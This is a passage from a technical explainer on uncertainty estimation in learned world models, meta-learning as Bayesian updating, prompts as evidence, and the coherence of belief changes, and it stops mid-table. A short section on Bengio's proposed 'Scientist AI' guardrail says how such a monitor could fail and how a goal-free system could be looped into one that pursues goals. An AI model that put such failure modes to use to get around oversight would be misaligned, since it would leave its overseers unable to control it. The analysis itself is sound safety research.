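$$\text{prior: } p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \qquad \text{posterior: } q(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

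The prior uses only the previous latent state and the action, while the posterior also uses the new image, $o_t$. Training pulls the two together, and other parts of the network learn to reconstruct the image and the reward from the latent state.

While the agent acts, each new image corrects the latent state. During imagination the model gets no images, so it draws $z_t$ from the prior and uses it as the next input. Dreamer learns its behaviour from the rewards in these imagined sequences.

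Developers usually measure doubt in such a model by training an ensemble to predict the next latent state and recording how much its members disagree. But agreement only suggests that the next latent state follows predictably from the current one, which may have stopped matching the world many steps earlier.

### Doubt can fade while the error grows

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether ensemble disagreement tracks the accumulated error in four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and running or hopping with three different bodies. For each task, they trained the model five times from different random seeds, with an ensemble of five predictors. From each run, they picked the ten states where the ensemble disagreed least and the ten where it disagreed most, and generated ten imagined 50-step rollouts from each. An extra decoder extracted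 the body's position from the latent state for comparison with a simulator running the same actions.

When imagined sequences started from familiar states, disagreement stayed low for all 50 steps while the error in body position grew. When they started from unfamiliar states, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the same low level, and the error also grew. This happened in two versions of the model, one with continuous latent states and one with categorical ones.

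Some of the fall in disagreement was predictable, because states chosen for extreme disagreement tend to be followed by less extreme ones. But that doesn't explain why the error kept growing, and a poor decoder can't explain much of it either. When Berger and colleagues let the model correct its latent state with a real image before each one-step prediction, the same decoder gave accurate positions from familiar starts, and the initial error from unfamiliar starts shrank.

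The proposed explanation is that rollouts drift towards latent states the model has seen often. Suppose a running robot trips into an unusual tangle of limbs. The model might predict that it returns to a normal stride within a few steps. Every later imagined step is then ordinary running, which all five predictors have learned well, so their predictions agree even though the real robot is still on the floor.

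The evidence for this drift comes from two-dimensional plots of the latent states, in which rollouts from unfamiliar states bent towards the most common paths. By contrast, a model that worked directly on body measurements became unstable and showed more ensemble disagreement, though that comparison used a different version of the running task. Berger and colleagues describe the drift as an observation, not a definitive finding. They also suggest, but did not test, that it comes from the way these models compress images and that better uncertainty estimates alone would not fix it.

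The drift also affects what the agent learns. Imagined rewards were systematically higher than the rewards the simulator gave for the same actions. A likely reason is that a trained agent has mostly seen itself succeed, so the well-known states are also the rewarding ones. An agent that learns from such rollouts would learn to overestimate how easily it recovers from mistakes.

### Trust multiplied along the rollout

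The Lucid World Model, which Wen and colleagues released in September 2026, carries doubt forward from one step to the next. Its evidential head gives each transition a doubt, the share of the forecast that rests on the prior. The trust in step $k$ is one minus its doubt $u_k$, rescaled so that the lowest doubt the model allows, 0.01, counts as full trust. Trust in the rollout is the product of the trust in its steps:

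$$\tau_k = \frac{1-u_k}{1-0.01}, \qquad C_n = \tau_1 \times \tau_2 \times \dots \times \tau_n$$

If every step has a trust of 0.98, the rollout's trust is the product of those values, which is 0.36 after 50 steps. The product can never rise, so returning to familiar states cannot restore trust. In an example from the paper, steps 3 and 4 of an eight-step rollout each have a doubt of 0.40, and the other steps have 0.01. Trust falls to 0.61 at step 3 and 0.37 at step 4, and stays there.

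Dreamer estimates the value of a rollout by combining its imagined rewards with estimates from a critic, a network that predicts the total future reward from a given state. As trust falls, the Lucid World Model shifts weight from the later imagined steps to the critic's estimates at earlier ones. In the example, the weight on the full eight-step rollout drops from 0.70 to 0.26.

This would fix only part of the problem in *Biased Dreams*. When a rollout began from an unfamiliar state, the ensemble's disagreement was high at first, and a running product would preserve that early warning. Disagreement stayed low throughout rollouts that began from a familiar state, so the product would fall steadily with the number of steps, no matter how wrong the rollout had become. Evidential doubt would do better from familiar states only if it responded to errors that the ensemble missed.

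Wen and colleagues tested discarding the least trusted fifth of imagined steps. On one task, this removed 32% of the error when they ranked steps by multiplied trust and 19% when they ranked them by single-step doubt. However, in a comparison on three tasks, discarding the deepest steps worked about as well as using trust, because later steps are worse on average. When they ranked steps only against others of equal depth, using trust removed 11% of the error, averaged over ten runs, and using the entropy of the forecast removed 3.6%. Trust therefore contains a modest amount of information beyond the step count.

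### How well the doubt detects trouble

Wen and colleagues added their method to four base world models and compared it with seventeen other measures of doubt, using eleven of them in each of two tests. In the first test, they opened a sealed room in a maze after training and checked whether doubt was higher there than in familiar places. The score is the chance that doubt is higher for a random view of the new room than for a random familiar view, so guessing scores 0.5.

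| Base model | Lucid World Model | Best of the alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| EMERALD | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| OC-STORM | 0.82 | 0.75 |

Many alternatives scored far below 0.5. An ensemble of three separately trained DreamerV3 models scored 0.21, which means it usually assigned *less* doubt to the new room. The walls looked familiar and the views were easy to predict, so the models' predictions agreed. With its sign reversed, the ensemble would have scored 0.79, slightly better than the Lucid World Model, but nobody would know in advance to reverse it, and the reversal might be wrong in a room with strange walls.

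In the second test, Wen and colleagues replaced the actions in imagined rollouts with random ones. The new measure rose more than any alternative in all 16 combinations of base model and task. With DreamerV3 on the walking task, it rose by 30%, compared with 4% for a latent ensemble. With R2-Dreamer in Crafter, a survival game, its lead was negligible, at 15% compared with 14% for the best alternative.

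A third experiment followed a simulated running cheetah through 20 consecutive falls. The doubt alarm went off before every fall, typically four steps ahead, while an alarm based on entropy never did. Such an alarm is less useful the more often it goes off when no fall follows.

In a single pair of runs through a maze with a repainted dead end, an agent that turned round whenever its doubt stayed above a threshold for three frames reached its goal in 190 steps. An agent with the same weights and random seed that did not act on doubt took 362 steps. The first agent turned round at step 24, while the second circled the dead end until step 262.

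A broader test gave a smaller gain. In 50 games of Crafter, the agent imagined eight futures at every step and chose the one with the best score. Weighting the scores by trust reduced deaths from 4.08 to 3.80 per thousand steps, or about 7%.

### Does the regulariser or the experience set the evidence?

The evidential head in the Lucid World Model, like others, needs a regulariser, a penalty that pulls evidence towards zero. The earlier objection to such penalties was that they make doubt a product of the developer's settings.

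Wen and colleagues answer this question with a proof for an idealised model that keeps a separate record for every state and action. In their formula, the prior gives each of $K$ outcomes a probability of at least $u/K$. The doubt $u$ therefore cannot exceed $K$ times the smallest probability in the forecast, and the penalty raises $u$ to exactly that limit.

For example, an action might have three possible outcomes that have occurred 6, 2 and 0 times. With a prior weight of 2, their forecast probabilities are 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07. The limit is three times the last probability, or 0.2, which is also the doubt from counting: 2/(2 + 8). With a penalty weight of 0.1, training settles at a doubt of 0.24. The regulariser adds the extra 0.04, which shrinks as data accumulates. An action nobody has tried gets a doubt of 1.

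The regulariser no longer matches counting when every outcome has occurred. Suppose a coin has landed heads 500 times and tails 500 times. The forecast is 0.5 for each, so the limit is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The regulariser pushes doubt to 1, the same as for a coin nobody has tossed, although counting would give 2/1,002, or about 0.002. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their method errs towards doubt in such cases. The coin is the extreme case, but it shows that this measure of doubt mixes ignorance with ordinary randomness.

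Results from trained networks are also mixed. Doubt about the next step fell from 0.194 to 0.093 as experience grew from 48,000 to 180,000 steps, even though the entropy of the forecasts rose. But the next-step prediction error fell 25-fold over the same period, while doubt only halved. Doubt remained high at 24 steps ahead, where the motion had become chaotic and further training could not make the prediction right. Wen and colleagues also varied the penalty weight about thirtyfold on one task and found little change in the reward the agent earned, but we can't tell from this whether the doubt itself changed. A developer can use doubt to rank imagined steps, but should not read a trust of 0.36 as a 36% chance that the rollout is right.

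### Subtracting doubt or adding it

Once an agent has an estimate of doubt, it can subtract it from the reward, cut the rollout short, give doubtful steps less weight in training, or seek doubt out to learn more. Suppose an agent compares two plans, in units where one point of doubt is worth one point of return:

| Plan | Imagined return | Doubt | Score with caution | Score with exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
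| A | 10 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 7 | 9 |

A cautious agent subtracts the doubt from the return and picks B, while an exploring agent adds the doubt and picks A. The cautious agent would also pick A if it subtracted less than two-thirds of a point of return for each point of doubt.

An agent that cannot correct its model, such as one that must learn from a fixed set of recordings, should be cautious, while one that is in a position to gather new observations or ask someone should explore.

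### Penalties and cut-offs

The standard penalty dates from 2020. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, wanted an agent to learn from recordings without exploiting errors in its world model. They replaced the reward $r$ with:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ is the estimated error of the model's next prediction and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that error is penalised. They proved that if $u$ is at least as large as the model's true error everywhere and $\lambda$ is large enough, the penalised return in the model is never higher than the true return. A plan that scores well in the model must then also do well in reality. But the required $\lambda$ can be very large. If the agent discounts future rewards by 1% per step and no reward exceeds 1, $\lambda$ must be 99, so an error of 0.01 on their scale would cancel almost the whole reward for a step.

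In practice, Yu and colleagues estimated the error from the model's predicted variance, which gives no such guarantee. An ensemble gives no guarantee either if its members share a mistake. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, disagreement stays above zero outside the training data, but it can still be far below the true error.

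*MOReL* (2020) used a cut-off instead. It classified state-action pairs as known or unknown, and reaching an unknown pair ended the rollout with a large negative reward. Yu and colleagues pointed out that a gradual penalty lets an agent take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states, which a cut-off prevents.

Penalties are still in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combined a penalty with a different learning algorithm, PPO, to train real robots from recorded data. Zymla and colleagues repeated the approach in simulation in 2026. Without a penalty, the robot's controller earned more imagined reward but visited more uncertain states. Raising the penalty reduced imagined reward but brought it closer to simulated reward.

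Zymla and colleagues' main method applies a cut-off while the world model is training, before any agent uses it. After the warm-up, they stop each rollout when disagreement reaches the level typical of two-step forecasts, but never before four steps. Rollouts lengthen as the model improves. This method reduced computation by 72% and lowered long-range error, as described in the previous section.

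They then replayed the same schedule of rollout lengths with the uncertainty check switched off, and accuracy was the same to within random variation. The gain therefore came from starting with short rollouts and moving to longer ones. The uncertainty estimate helped by finding a good schedule automatically, but a developer who already has a good schedule doesn't need the estimate. Controllers trained in the resulting world model were not clearly better than those trained in a model with fixed-length rollouts.

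### Giving doubtful steps less weight

A penalty lowers the imagined reward of a doubtful plan, whereas weighting leaves that reward unchanged and reduces how much the agent learns from the plan. In WIMLE, Aghabozorgi and colleagues use the 1/(σ + 1) weights described earlier, where σ is the total uncertainty estimated by an ensemble of seven models. Real experience always has a weight of 1. Later imagined steps usually have a larger σ, so their influence on learning fades without a fixed cut-off.

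On a task in which a simulated humanoid learns to run, a copy of WIMLE that gave every imagined step full weight learned more slowly than WIMLE itself. Early in training, the unweighted copy could do worse than a version with no world model. With weighting, performance improved as rollouts grew from one step to six, and held steady at eight. On the same task, WIMLE's sample efficiency, or how much it learned from a given amount of experience, was over 50% higher than that of its strongest competitor.

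Aghabozorgi and colleagues tested 40 tasks, but all of them used direct measurements of the body instead of camera images, and no rollout was longer than eight steps. Their results therefore do not show whether weighting would still work under the drift that Berger and colleagues found in latent models over 50 steps. If σ falls back to its familiar level while the error grows, the wrong steps will regain their weight.

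### Seeking doubt out

*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) introduced Plan2Explore, which uses disagreement among an ensemble of predictors as a reward. The agent imagines sequences, prefers those where the predictors disagree, and carries them out to gather data. Once the predictors have trained on the new data they agree more, so the reward fades and the agent moves on. A reward for total uncertainty would not fade this way, because an agent could keep collecting it from a screen of random noise.

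*EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost and colleagues, 2026) uses doubt to find things that are out of sight. Its model is trained to generate several possible futures for the same plan. The system scores each plan by how close those futures come to the goal, plus a bonus for how much they vary. In a large maze with a limited view, two versions succeeded 84% and 86% of the time, compared with 64.5% for a model that predicts a single future. Letting the single-future model consider 20 times as many candidate plans raised its success only to 74%.

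Feng and colleagues measured the effects of predicting several futures and of the bonus separately, in simulated kitchens where a robot had to find an object such as a fridge. Over 60 attempts per method, the robot succeeded 45% of the time with the single-future model, 72% when the model predicted several futures, and 80% when the bonus was added. Most of the gain therefore came from representing several possibilities rather than from the bonus for seeking them out.

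The bonus helped more when the robot could not already see its goal. When less than half of the goal was visible at the start, the bonus raised successes from one in six attempts to five in six. When the goal was almost fully visible, successes fell from 21 out of 22 to 19 out of 22. The samples are small and the drop could easily be chance, but it is what one would expect if the bonus makes the robot explore unnecessarily, such as by looking behind the counter when it can already see the fridge.

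The variation in these futures comes from repeated samples of a single model, so it does not measure epistemic uncertainty alone. For example, a fridge's position varies between kitchens, so training on more kitchens will not show the robot where the fridge is in this one, though turning around may. The bonus could also draw the robot towards something that stays unpredictable however long it looks. Feng and colleagues set the size of the bonus by hand and leave automatic adjustment to future work.

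## Training a system to revise its beliefs from few observations

When a robot turns around and sees the fridge, it should revise its model of the kitchen. An uncertainty estimate shows that the old model was unreliable, but not what the robot should believe now. Using Bayes' rule would require a list of every hypothesis about a real kitchen, which nobody can write, so a developer can instead use meta-learning to train a network to revise the model.

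### The training loop

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, describe a version called memory-based meta-learning. The developer repeats five steps:

1. Draw a task at random, such as a coin with some particular bias, without telling the network which one it is.
2. Reset the network's memory to a fixed starting state.
3. Generate a sequence from the task. The network forecasts each item from what it has seen so far, then sees the item.
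4. Score every forecast by its log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability the network gave to what happened. A forecast of 50% costs 1 bit either way. A forecast of 80% costs 0.32 bits if the event happens and 2.32 if it does not.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the total loss, and start again with a new task.

After training, the developer freezes the weights, so only the network's memory changes when it is given a new coin. In a recurrent network, the memory is an internal state that is updated with each new item. In a Transformer (the design behind most language models), it is the stretch of input the network can look back over. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues proved in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) that a predictor without memory, however large, cannot in general make the right forecast, because that forecast depends on what came before.

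### Why the best forecast is the posterior predictive

Suppose half the training coins land heads 80% of the time and the other half 20%. The developer generates a million sequences, and the network has just seen heads, heads, heads, tails. An 80% coin starts this way with probability 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.1024, and a 20% coin with probability 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.0064. On average, the million sequences include:

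| Coin | Sequences with this start | Of these, next toss is heads |
|---|---|---|
| 80% heads | 51,200 | 40,960 |
| 20% heads | 3,200 | 640 |
| Both | 54,400 | 41,600 |

The network cannot tell these 54,400 sequences apart, so it has to give the same forecast $q$ in all of them. If a share $p$ of them continue with heads, its average loss is:

$$-p\log_2 q - (1-p)\log_2(1-q)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $q$ to zero gives $q = p$. The best forecast is therefore 41,600 / 54,400, or 0.76.

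Bayes' rule gives the same number. Of the sequences that start this way, 51,200 / 54,400 or 94% come from an 80% coin, which is the posterior probability of that coin. Averaging the two coins' forecasts with these weights gives 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.76. The argument works for any set of tasks $\theta$ and any sequence so far, $x_{<t}$. The forecast with the lowest average loss is:

$$\pi^*(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t})$$

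This is the posterior predictive distribution, whose prior is the frequency of each task in training. Sampling tasks and sequences produces outcomes in these proportions, and the log loss is lowest on average when the network's predictions match them.

The proof is about the best possible forecaster. A trained network comes close to it only if the network can represent it and training finds the right weights. Even then, the forecasts are the best on average only when each kind of task comes up as often as it did in training.

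Ortega and colleagues trained a network with 20 memory cells on 100,000 sequences of ten tosses, from coins of every bias. Plotted in two dimensions, its memory states formed a grid much like a table of how many heads and tails it had seen. The theory doesn't guarantee accuracy on sequences longer than those in training, where accuracy depends on how well the network generalises.

A developer can also measure how uncertain a network trained this way is about a probability. Bengs and colleagues argued that a loss on outcomes cannot teach a network this uncertainty. Sequences help because they contain several outcomes from the same task. Before any toss, the network trained on 80% and 20% coins forecasts heads at 0.5, just as a network trained only on fair coins would. The developer can then add an imaginary head to the input and get a new forecast. The first network's forecast should rise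 to 0.68, while the second's should stay at 0.5. A large change means that the network is still very uncertain about the coin's bias.

### When the truth lies outside the training tasks

If every bias is equally common in training, the ideal learner's forecast for heads is (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2). Here it is beside the ideal learner that trained only on 80% and 20% coins:

| Tosses seen | Trained on every bias | Trained on 80% and 20% coins |
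|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 heads, 1 tail | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 10 heads | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 54 heads, 46 tails | 0.54 | 0.80 |

In the first three rows, the learners disagree reasonably because they have different experience. In the last row the coin is fair, and the second learner is badly wrong. Each head multiplies its odds on the 80% coin by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. After 54 heads and 46 tails, a difference of eight, the odds are 4⁸, or 65,536 to 1. With 46 heads and 54 tails, the learner would have been equally sure of the 20% coin. After 100 tosses of a fair coin, the second learner has a 92% chance of giving one of its two wrong answers odds of at least 16 to 1.

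The agent with two empty boxes failed in the same way, because its list of hypotheses did not include the truth. Somebody wrote that list and could have checked it, whereas a trained network's list is implicit in its training data. When that data is a large mixture of tasks, perhaps nobody knows what the list contains.

The failure shows in the losses. An 80% coin should land heads about 80 times in 100, with a standard deviation of 4, so 54 heads is 6.5 standard deviations too few. A learner that correctly forecasts 80% has an average loss of about 0.72 bits per toss, but this one's is about 1.25. A developer who compares the actual loss with the loss the forecasts imply can tell that something is wrong, but not what. A real network may also behave differently from the ideal here, because it will almost never have seen such a sequence in training.

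The obvious remedy is to train on a wider range of tasks, but this slows learning when the narrow assumption was right. Over 100 tosses with 80 heads, the total loss is 76 bits for the learner trained on every bias and 73 bits for the two-coin learner. With 54 heads, the totals are 103 and 125 bits. In this example, wider training adds little loss when the narrow assumption is right and avoids much more when it is wrong, but the added loss grows with the number of possibilities the learner has to rule out.

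### Adapting the weights instead

Other methods change the weights when a new task arrives. The best known is MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which Chelsea Finn and colleagues introduced in 2017. Training searches for starting weights from which a few steps of gradient descent on a new task's examples give good predictions. The developer chooses gradient descent as the update rule in advance, whereas in memory-based meta-learning the network has to learn its own update rule.

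That restriction can matter even for a coin. Suppose a model consists of one number, the log-odds of heads, which starts at zero and adapts by one gradient step on the summed loss. The number then changes in proportion to heads minus tails. If the developer picks the step size that gives the correct forecast of 0.76 after three heads and a tail, the model forecasts 0.997 after ten heads in a row. The posterior predictive levels off at 0.80, because no training coin lands heads more often than that. A larger network could learn starting weights that allow for this limit.

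The two approaches may be closer in practice than this suggests. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) cites work that interprets MAML as a form of Bayesian inference, and other work suggesting that MAML's solutions resemble those of memory-based methods.

### Tests against exact answers

Mikulik and colleagues ran the first targeted test of the theory, using 14 tasks simple enough to have exact Bayesian solutions. In ten of them, the network predicted the next item in a sequence. In the other four, it chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts, which meant balancing the machine that had paid best so far against the chance to learn about the other. Each episode lasted 20 steps, and they trained ten networks per task from different random starts.

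The trained networks' forecasts and winnings were almost identical to those of the exact solutions. In the examples shown, this was still true when an episode ran to 30 steps. Networks that could see only the last few steps did much worse.

Mikulik and colleagues also tested whether the networks' memory holds the same information as the exact Bayesian solution. They trained a small model to translate a network's memory state into the state of the exact solution, such as a count of heads and tails. Starting from the translated state, the exact solution gave the same output as the network. Translating in the other direction sometimes failed, probably because the networks also stored the order of the tosses, which the counts leave out. The match between memory states is weaker evidence than the match between outputs, because in the slot-machine tasks the states of untrained networks often translated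 about as well.

In these tasks, the coin stayed the same until the episode ended and the memory was reset. A real environment can change without warning, and then old evidence should count for less. Suppose there is a 10% chance before each toss that somebody swaps the 80% coin for the 20% coin, or the reverse. After ten heads and then three tails, a learner that assumes a fixed coin still forecasts heads at 0.80, while one that allows for swaps forecasts 0.31.

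Genewein and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks can learn to do this. They generated sequences of 256 tosses in which the coin's bias changed at hidden moments, and compared several kinds of network with exact algorithms that average over all the points where the bias might have changed. When changes came at regular intervals, the networks learned the schedule and did as well as a predictor given the time of each change. When changes followed a random pattern, the best training run of almost every type of network came close to the exact algorithm, though a simple recurrent network did slightly worse on one pattern.

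The networks also learned the assumptions in their training data. Genewein and colleagues tested networks on a different pattern of changes from the one they were trained on. Networks trained on one pattern did about as badly as the exact algorithm that assumes that pattern, while networks trained on another did slightly better than the corresponding algorithm. The networks that had learned their training pattern best seemed to be the least robust. Errors also grew on sequences of up to 4,096 tosses, but performance did not collapse.

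These experiments show that ordinary training can produce Bayesian forecasters, at least for coins, dice and similar tasks. For more complicated tasks, developers usually have no exact answer to compare the forecasts with, so they have to rely on indirect checks.

### Prompts as evidence

A language model's training data comes from a vast number of sources, such as authors, topics and kinds of document. Predicting the next word means working out which source the text came from, so ordinary language-model training resembles the loop above. On this view, the theory predicts in-context learning, and a prompt is evidence that changes the model's posterior.

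Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* to work out what a prompt can and cannot do. They trained networks on coins of every bias, then tried to turn them into ideal predictors for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. In theory, a long enough prompt of ordinary tosses will achieve this, because the posterior will concentrate on 20%. Six tosses are too few. After one head and five tails, the predicted probability of heads is 0.25, and it keeps changing with further tosses instead of staying at 0.20.

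The second target was a mixture, half 20% coins and half 80% coins. This time, no prompt of any length works in theory, because a model that starts from coins of every bias always has a posterior with a single peak after a run of tosses, and this target has two. In the experiments, even "soft" prompts of six or 25 entries, which are strings of numbers tuned by gradient descent that match no real toss, did not reach the ideal. Retraining all the weights did reach it. LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it trains only small additions to the weights, also reached it when applied to a Transformer.

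A prompt can select among the possibilities that a model learned in training, but it may not be able to give the model new starting assumptions. A developer who wants a model to start out undecided between two specific hypotheses may have to change its weights.

The theory does not cover everything the networks did. A soft prompt of six entries made them ideal predictors of the 20% coin, which the best prompt of six real tosses could not do. Soft prompts also made an untrained Transformer predict quite well, although it had no learned prior to update, so good performance after a prompt does not prove that a network is doing Bayesian updating.

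The argument is also harder to apply to large language models, because nobody can write down the distribution of tasks in their training data. Genewein and colleagues expect models to get closer to the Bayesian ideal as they improve, but say a given model may fall short because of limited data, imperfect training or unfamiliar inputs. Separate tests are needed to find out whether language models revise their beliefs coherently.

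### World models that adapt to new dynamics

World models need the same ability when actions start to have different effects, for example because a floor has become slippery. In 2025 and 2026, several teams built world models that learn such changes from a limited number of observations.

*Context and Diversity Matter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a model called L2World on simulated mazes and on carts that balance poles. *Scaling to Adapt* (Yan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used grid worlds such as MechanismGrid, where hidden rules change what a command does, for instance by rotating its direction. The model was trained on single rules and tested on pairs of those rules. *LeMémoire* (Pinon, Orsini and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that stores every action it has taken in the current world, along with the result. The system summarises these records in a short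 code that its predictor uses, and keeps the memory from one attempt at a task to the next.

All three keep their weights frozen in a new environment. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (Onoda, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a model, WARC, that keeps training during play. WARC predicts the next frame of a game and takes 20 gradient steps after every move. The games come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which players have to discover each game's rules for themselves.

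| Model | What is new | Experience | Measure | With little or no adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2World | A maze | 1,000 frames | Quality of the predicted image, in decibels | 16.4 | 24.7 |
| MechanismGrid model | A pair of movement rules | 256 transitions | Next state predicted correctly | 31.6% | 69.3% |
| LeMémoire | Rotated or rescaled commands, or a stronger push | One earlier episode | Error in the predicted position of a pushed block | 31 pixels | 12 pixels |
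| WARC | The rules of a game | 100 occurrences of a rule | Rules predicted reliably | About 4%, with frozen weights | 62% |

For WARC, "reliably" means that accuracy on the squares a rule changes, averaged over its occurrences so far, reached 70% and stayed there. Only about one rule in five met this standard within ten occurrences. Onoda and colleagues ignored the unchanged squares because copying the previous frame gets 98.8% of all squares right. LeMémoire adapts faster. Another 149 episodes reduced its error only from 12 pixels to 10.

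#### Recognising an environment or learning it

Wang and colleagues distinguish two processes that can look like adaptation. A model may recognise which of its training environments it is in, or it may learn the new environment from observations. A model that only recognises training environments has the same problem as the two-coin learner. Their upper bound on its error includes a term for the gap between the new environment and the closest training environment, and more observations do not remove that term.

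Which of these a model does depends on how varied its training is. One version of L2World was trained on 128 mazes and another on 32,000, with the same total number of frames. After 10,000 frames of context, the first scored 26.0 decibels in familiar mazes but 21.5 in new ones, while the second scored about 25 in both. Variety also had a drawback, as with the coins. A model trained on 8,000 versions of the cart-and-pole task overtook one trained on four only after it had seen more than ten steps.

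More training on too few environments can make a model generalise worse. An early copy of the four-version model, for example, generalised better than the final one. Yan and colleagues found something similar with much more computation. Past a certain point, their model's error on its training rules kept falling while its error on unseen pairs rose, although observations from the new environment still helped.

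#### Checking that the model uses the evidence

Yan and colleagues tested whether a model that improves after 256 observations is learning the environment's rules or only adapting to its appearance. They changed the observations and kept everything else fixed. With no observations, the model predicted 31.8% of next states correctly. With observations from the right rules, it scored 69.1%, even if they came from a different layout. With observations from the same layout under the wrong rules, it scored 22.0%, worse than with none. Repeating a single observation 256 times gave 36.8%, so the model did not count copies as independent evidence.

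Pinon and colleagues ran a similar check on a task where a robot pushes a block to a target under several changes at once. The robot succeeded 53% of the time with its own memory, 40% with an empty one and 20% with a memory from another world. Updating confidently on irrelevant evidence can do more harm than not updating, which is a risk for any agent that carries memories into a new setting without noticing that the rules have changed. When the world changed every 25 episodes, a version of LeMémoire that kept only its last 50 observations took about ten episodes to readapt.

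#### Memory or new weights?

The 2026 results conflict on whether a system adapts better by using a memory or by updating its weights. LeMémoire succeeded in 72% of block-pushing attempts when the physical changes were larger than any in training. The same underlying model succeeded in 50% without a memory and 49% when it updated its weights instead. But when Onoda and colleagues replaced WARC's weight updates with a recurrent memory, the share of rules it never predicted reliably rose from 31% to 86%.

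The most likely explanation is the difference in training. Pinon and colleagues trained on many worlds that varied in friction, inertia and the effect of commands, and most of their tests involved similar changes, so the network could learn in advance which kinds of change to detect. WARC had trained on only about 17 games, and each new game had its own rules. Wang and colleagues say this is too little variety for a network to learn a general way of learning, so it has to learn each new game by gradient descent. WARC's weight updates also use many more gradient steps than those of the method LeMémoire beat. Nobody has yet compared the two methods on the same tasks with the same training.

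Gains in action were smaller than gains in prediction. WARC raised a simple game-playing program's score from 0.17 to 0.52 out of 100. Even with perfect predictions, the program scored only 1.44, so most of its shortfall had other causes, such as not working out the goal of the game. On recordings from real robots, the right memory reduced prediction error by 1.3%.

#### Do these models know how much they have learned?

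The main experiments in all four papers measure accuracy, image quality or success at a task. They do not check whether the models' confidence matches their accuracy as observations accumulate.

This is hard to check for two of the models, LeMémoire and the MechanismGrid model, because they predict a single next state and are trained to minimise squared error. The best forecast under squared error is the average over all the worlds that fit the observations, which doesn't show how much those worlds differ. If a command moves the robot left in half of those worlds and right in the other half, the best single forecast is that the robot stays where it is, which happens in none of them. The forecast improves as evidence comes in, but it can be the same for a robot that will stay still and one that could go either way.

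L2World predicts a spread as well as an average, and WARC gives a probability for the colour of every square, so a developer could test their calibration directly. The developer would group forecasts by the number of observations the model had received, such as zero, ten and 100, and check calibration within each group. A model could be well calibrated overall but overconfident in its early forecasts, when an agent most needs accurate uncertainty estimates to decide whether to explore before acting.

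### A posterior over explanations

A memory-based learner makes forecasts without stating its hypotheses. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more ambitious system, "Scientist AI". They want to train a network to approximate the posterior over explanations of the data. One part would generate theories about the world, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. The system would have no goals of its own. It could help scientists, and it could also act as a guardrail by estimating the chance that another AI's planned action would cause harm.

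The case for averaging over explanations is clearest when an unlikely explanation matters a lot. Suppose that, given the evidence, there is a 90% chance that an action is harmless and a 10% chance that it is disastrous. A system that acts only on the most probable explanation allows the action, while a system that averages reports the 10% chance of disaster and can block it.

The 2025 paper sets out a research plan and does not report a working system. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, that year to pursue the plan.

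The conditions in the coin proof suggest where the plan could fail. If the true explanation is not among those the system considers, the system may become as certain of a false one as the two-coin learner was, and a guardrail that favors a false explanation at 65,536 to 1 will not ask for help. Allowing any explanation that can be written in a rich enough language makes this omission less likely, but it also makes the posterior much harder to approximate, and there is no exact answer to check the approximation against. The choice of prior also matters, because two explanations can fit all the data so far and still predict different results for an action nobody has tried.

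Another objection is that someone may turn a system without goals into one that pursues them. Anyone who can ask it which action is most likely to achieve some result can put that question in a loop and act on each answer. The safety of the combined system then depends on who controls the loop as well as on how well the network estimates probabilities.

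## Testing whether changes of belief are coherent

Researchers can check whether a language model's beliefs before and after it sees some evidence are coherent, even when nobody knows the exact posterior or the right answer.

### Beliefs should not move in a predictable direction

Suppose the agent in the box example gives B a probability of 0.6 and is about to read its sensor, which fires 80% of the time for B and 30% for A. The agent should expect the sensor to fire with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. If it fires, Bayes' rule raises the probability of B to 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.8. If it does not, the probability falls to 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.3. The average of these posteriors, weighted by the probability of each reading, is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, which equals the agent's initial probability for B.

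The same holds for any hypothesis $h$ and any set of possible observations $e$:

$$\sum_e P(e)\,P(h \mid e) = \sum_e P(h, e) = P(h)$$

Before new evidence arrives, a coherent agent's expected posterior equals its prior. Statisticians call this the martingale property. If an agent expects the evidence to make it more confident in a claim on average, it should already be more confident.

An agent that moves to 0.9 when the sensor fires and 0.5 when it does not has an average posterior of 0.74, which is 0.14 above its prior of 0.60. An observer can predict this average upward drift before anyone reads the sensor, and can make money from it. The observer pays the agent 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if the object is in B, and sells it back after the reading for 0.90 or 0.50. To remove the risk, the observer also sells the agent four-tenths of a ticket that pays 1 if the sensor fires. The agent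 values a whole ticket at 0.60, so it pays 0.24. The observer's profit is 0.14 whether or not the sensor fires. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book.

However, several bad ways of updating also pass the test:

| Agent | Sensor fires (60%) | Sensor does not fire (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
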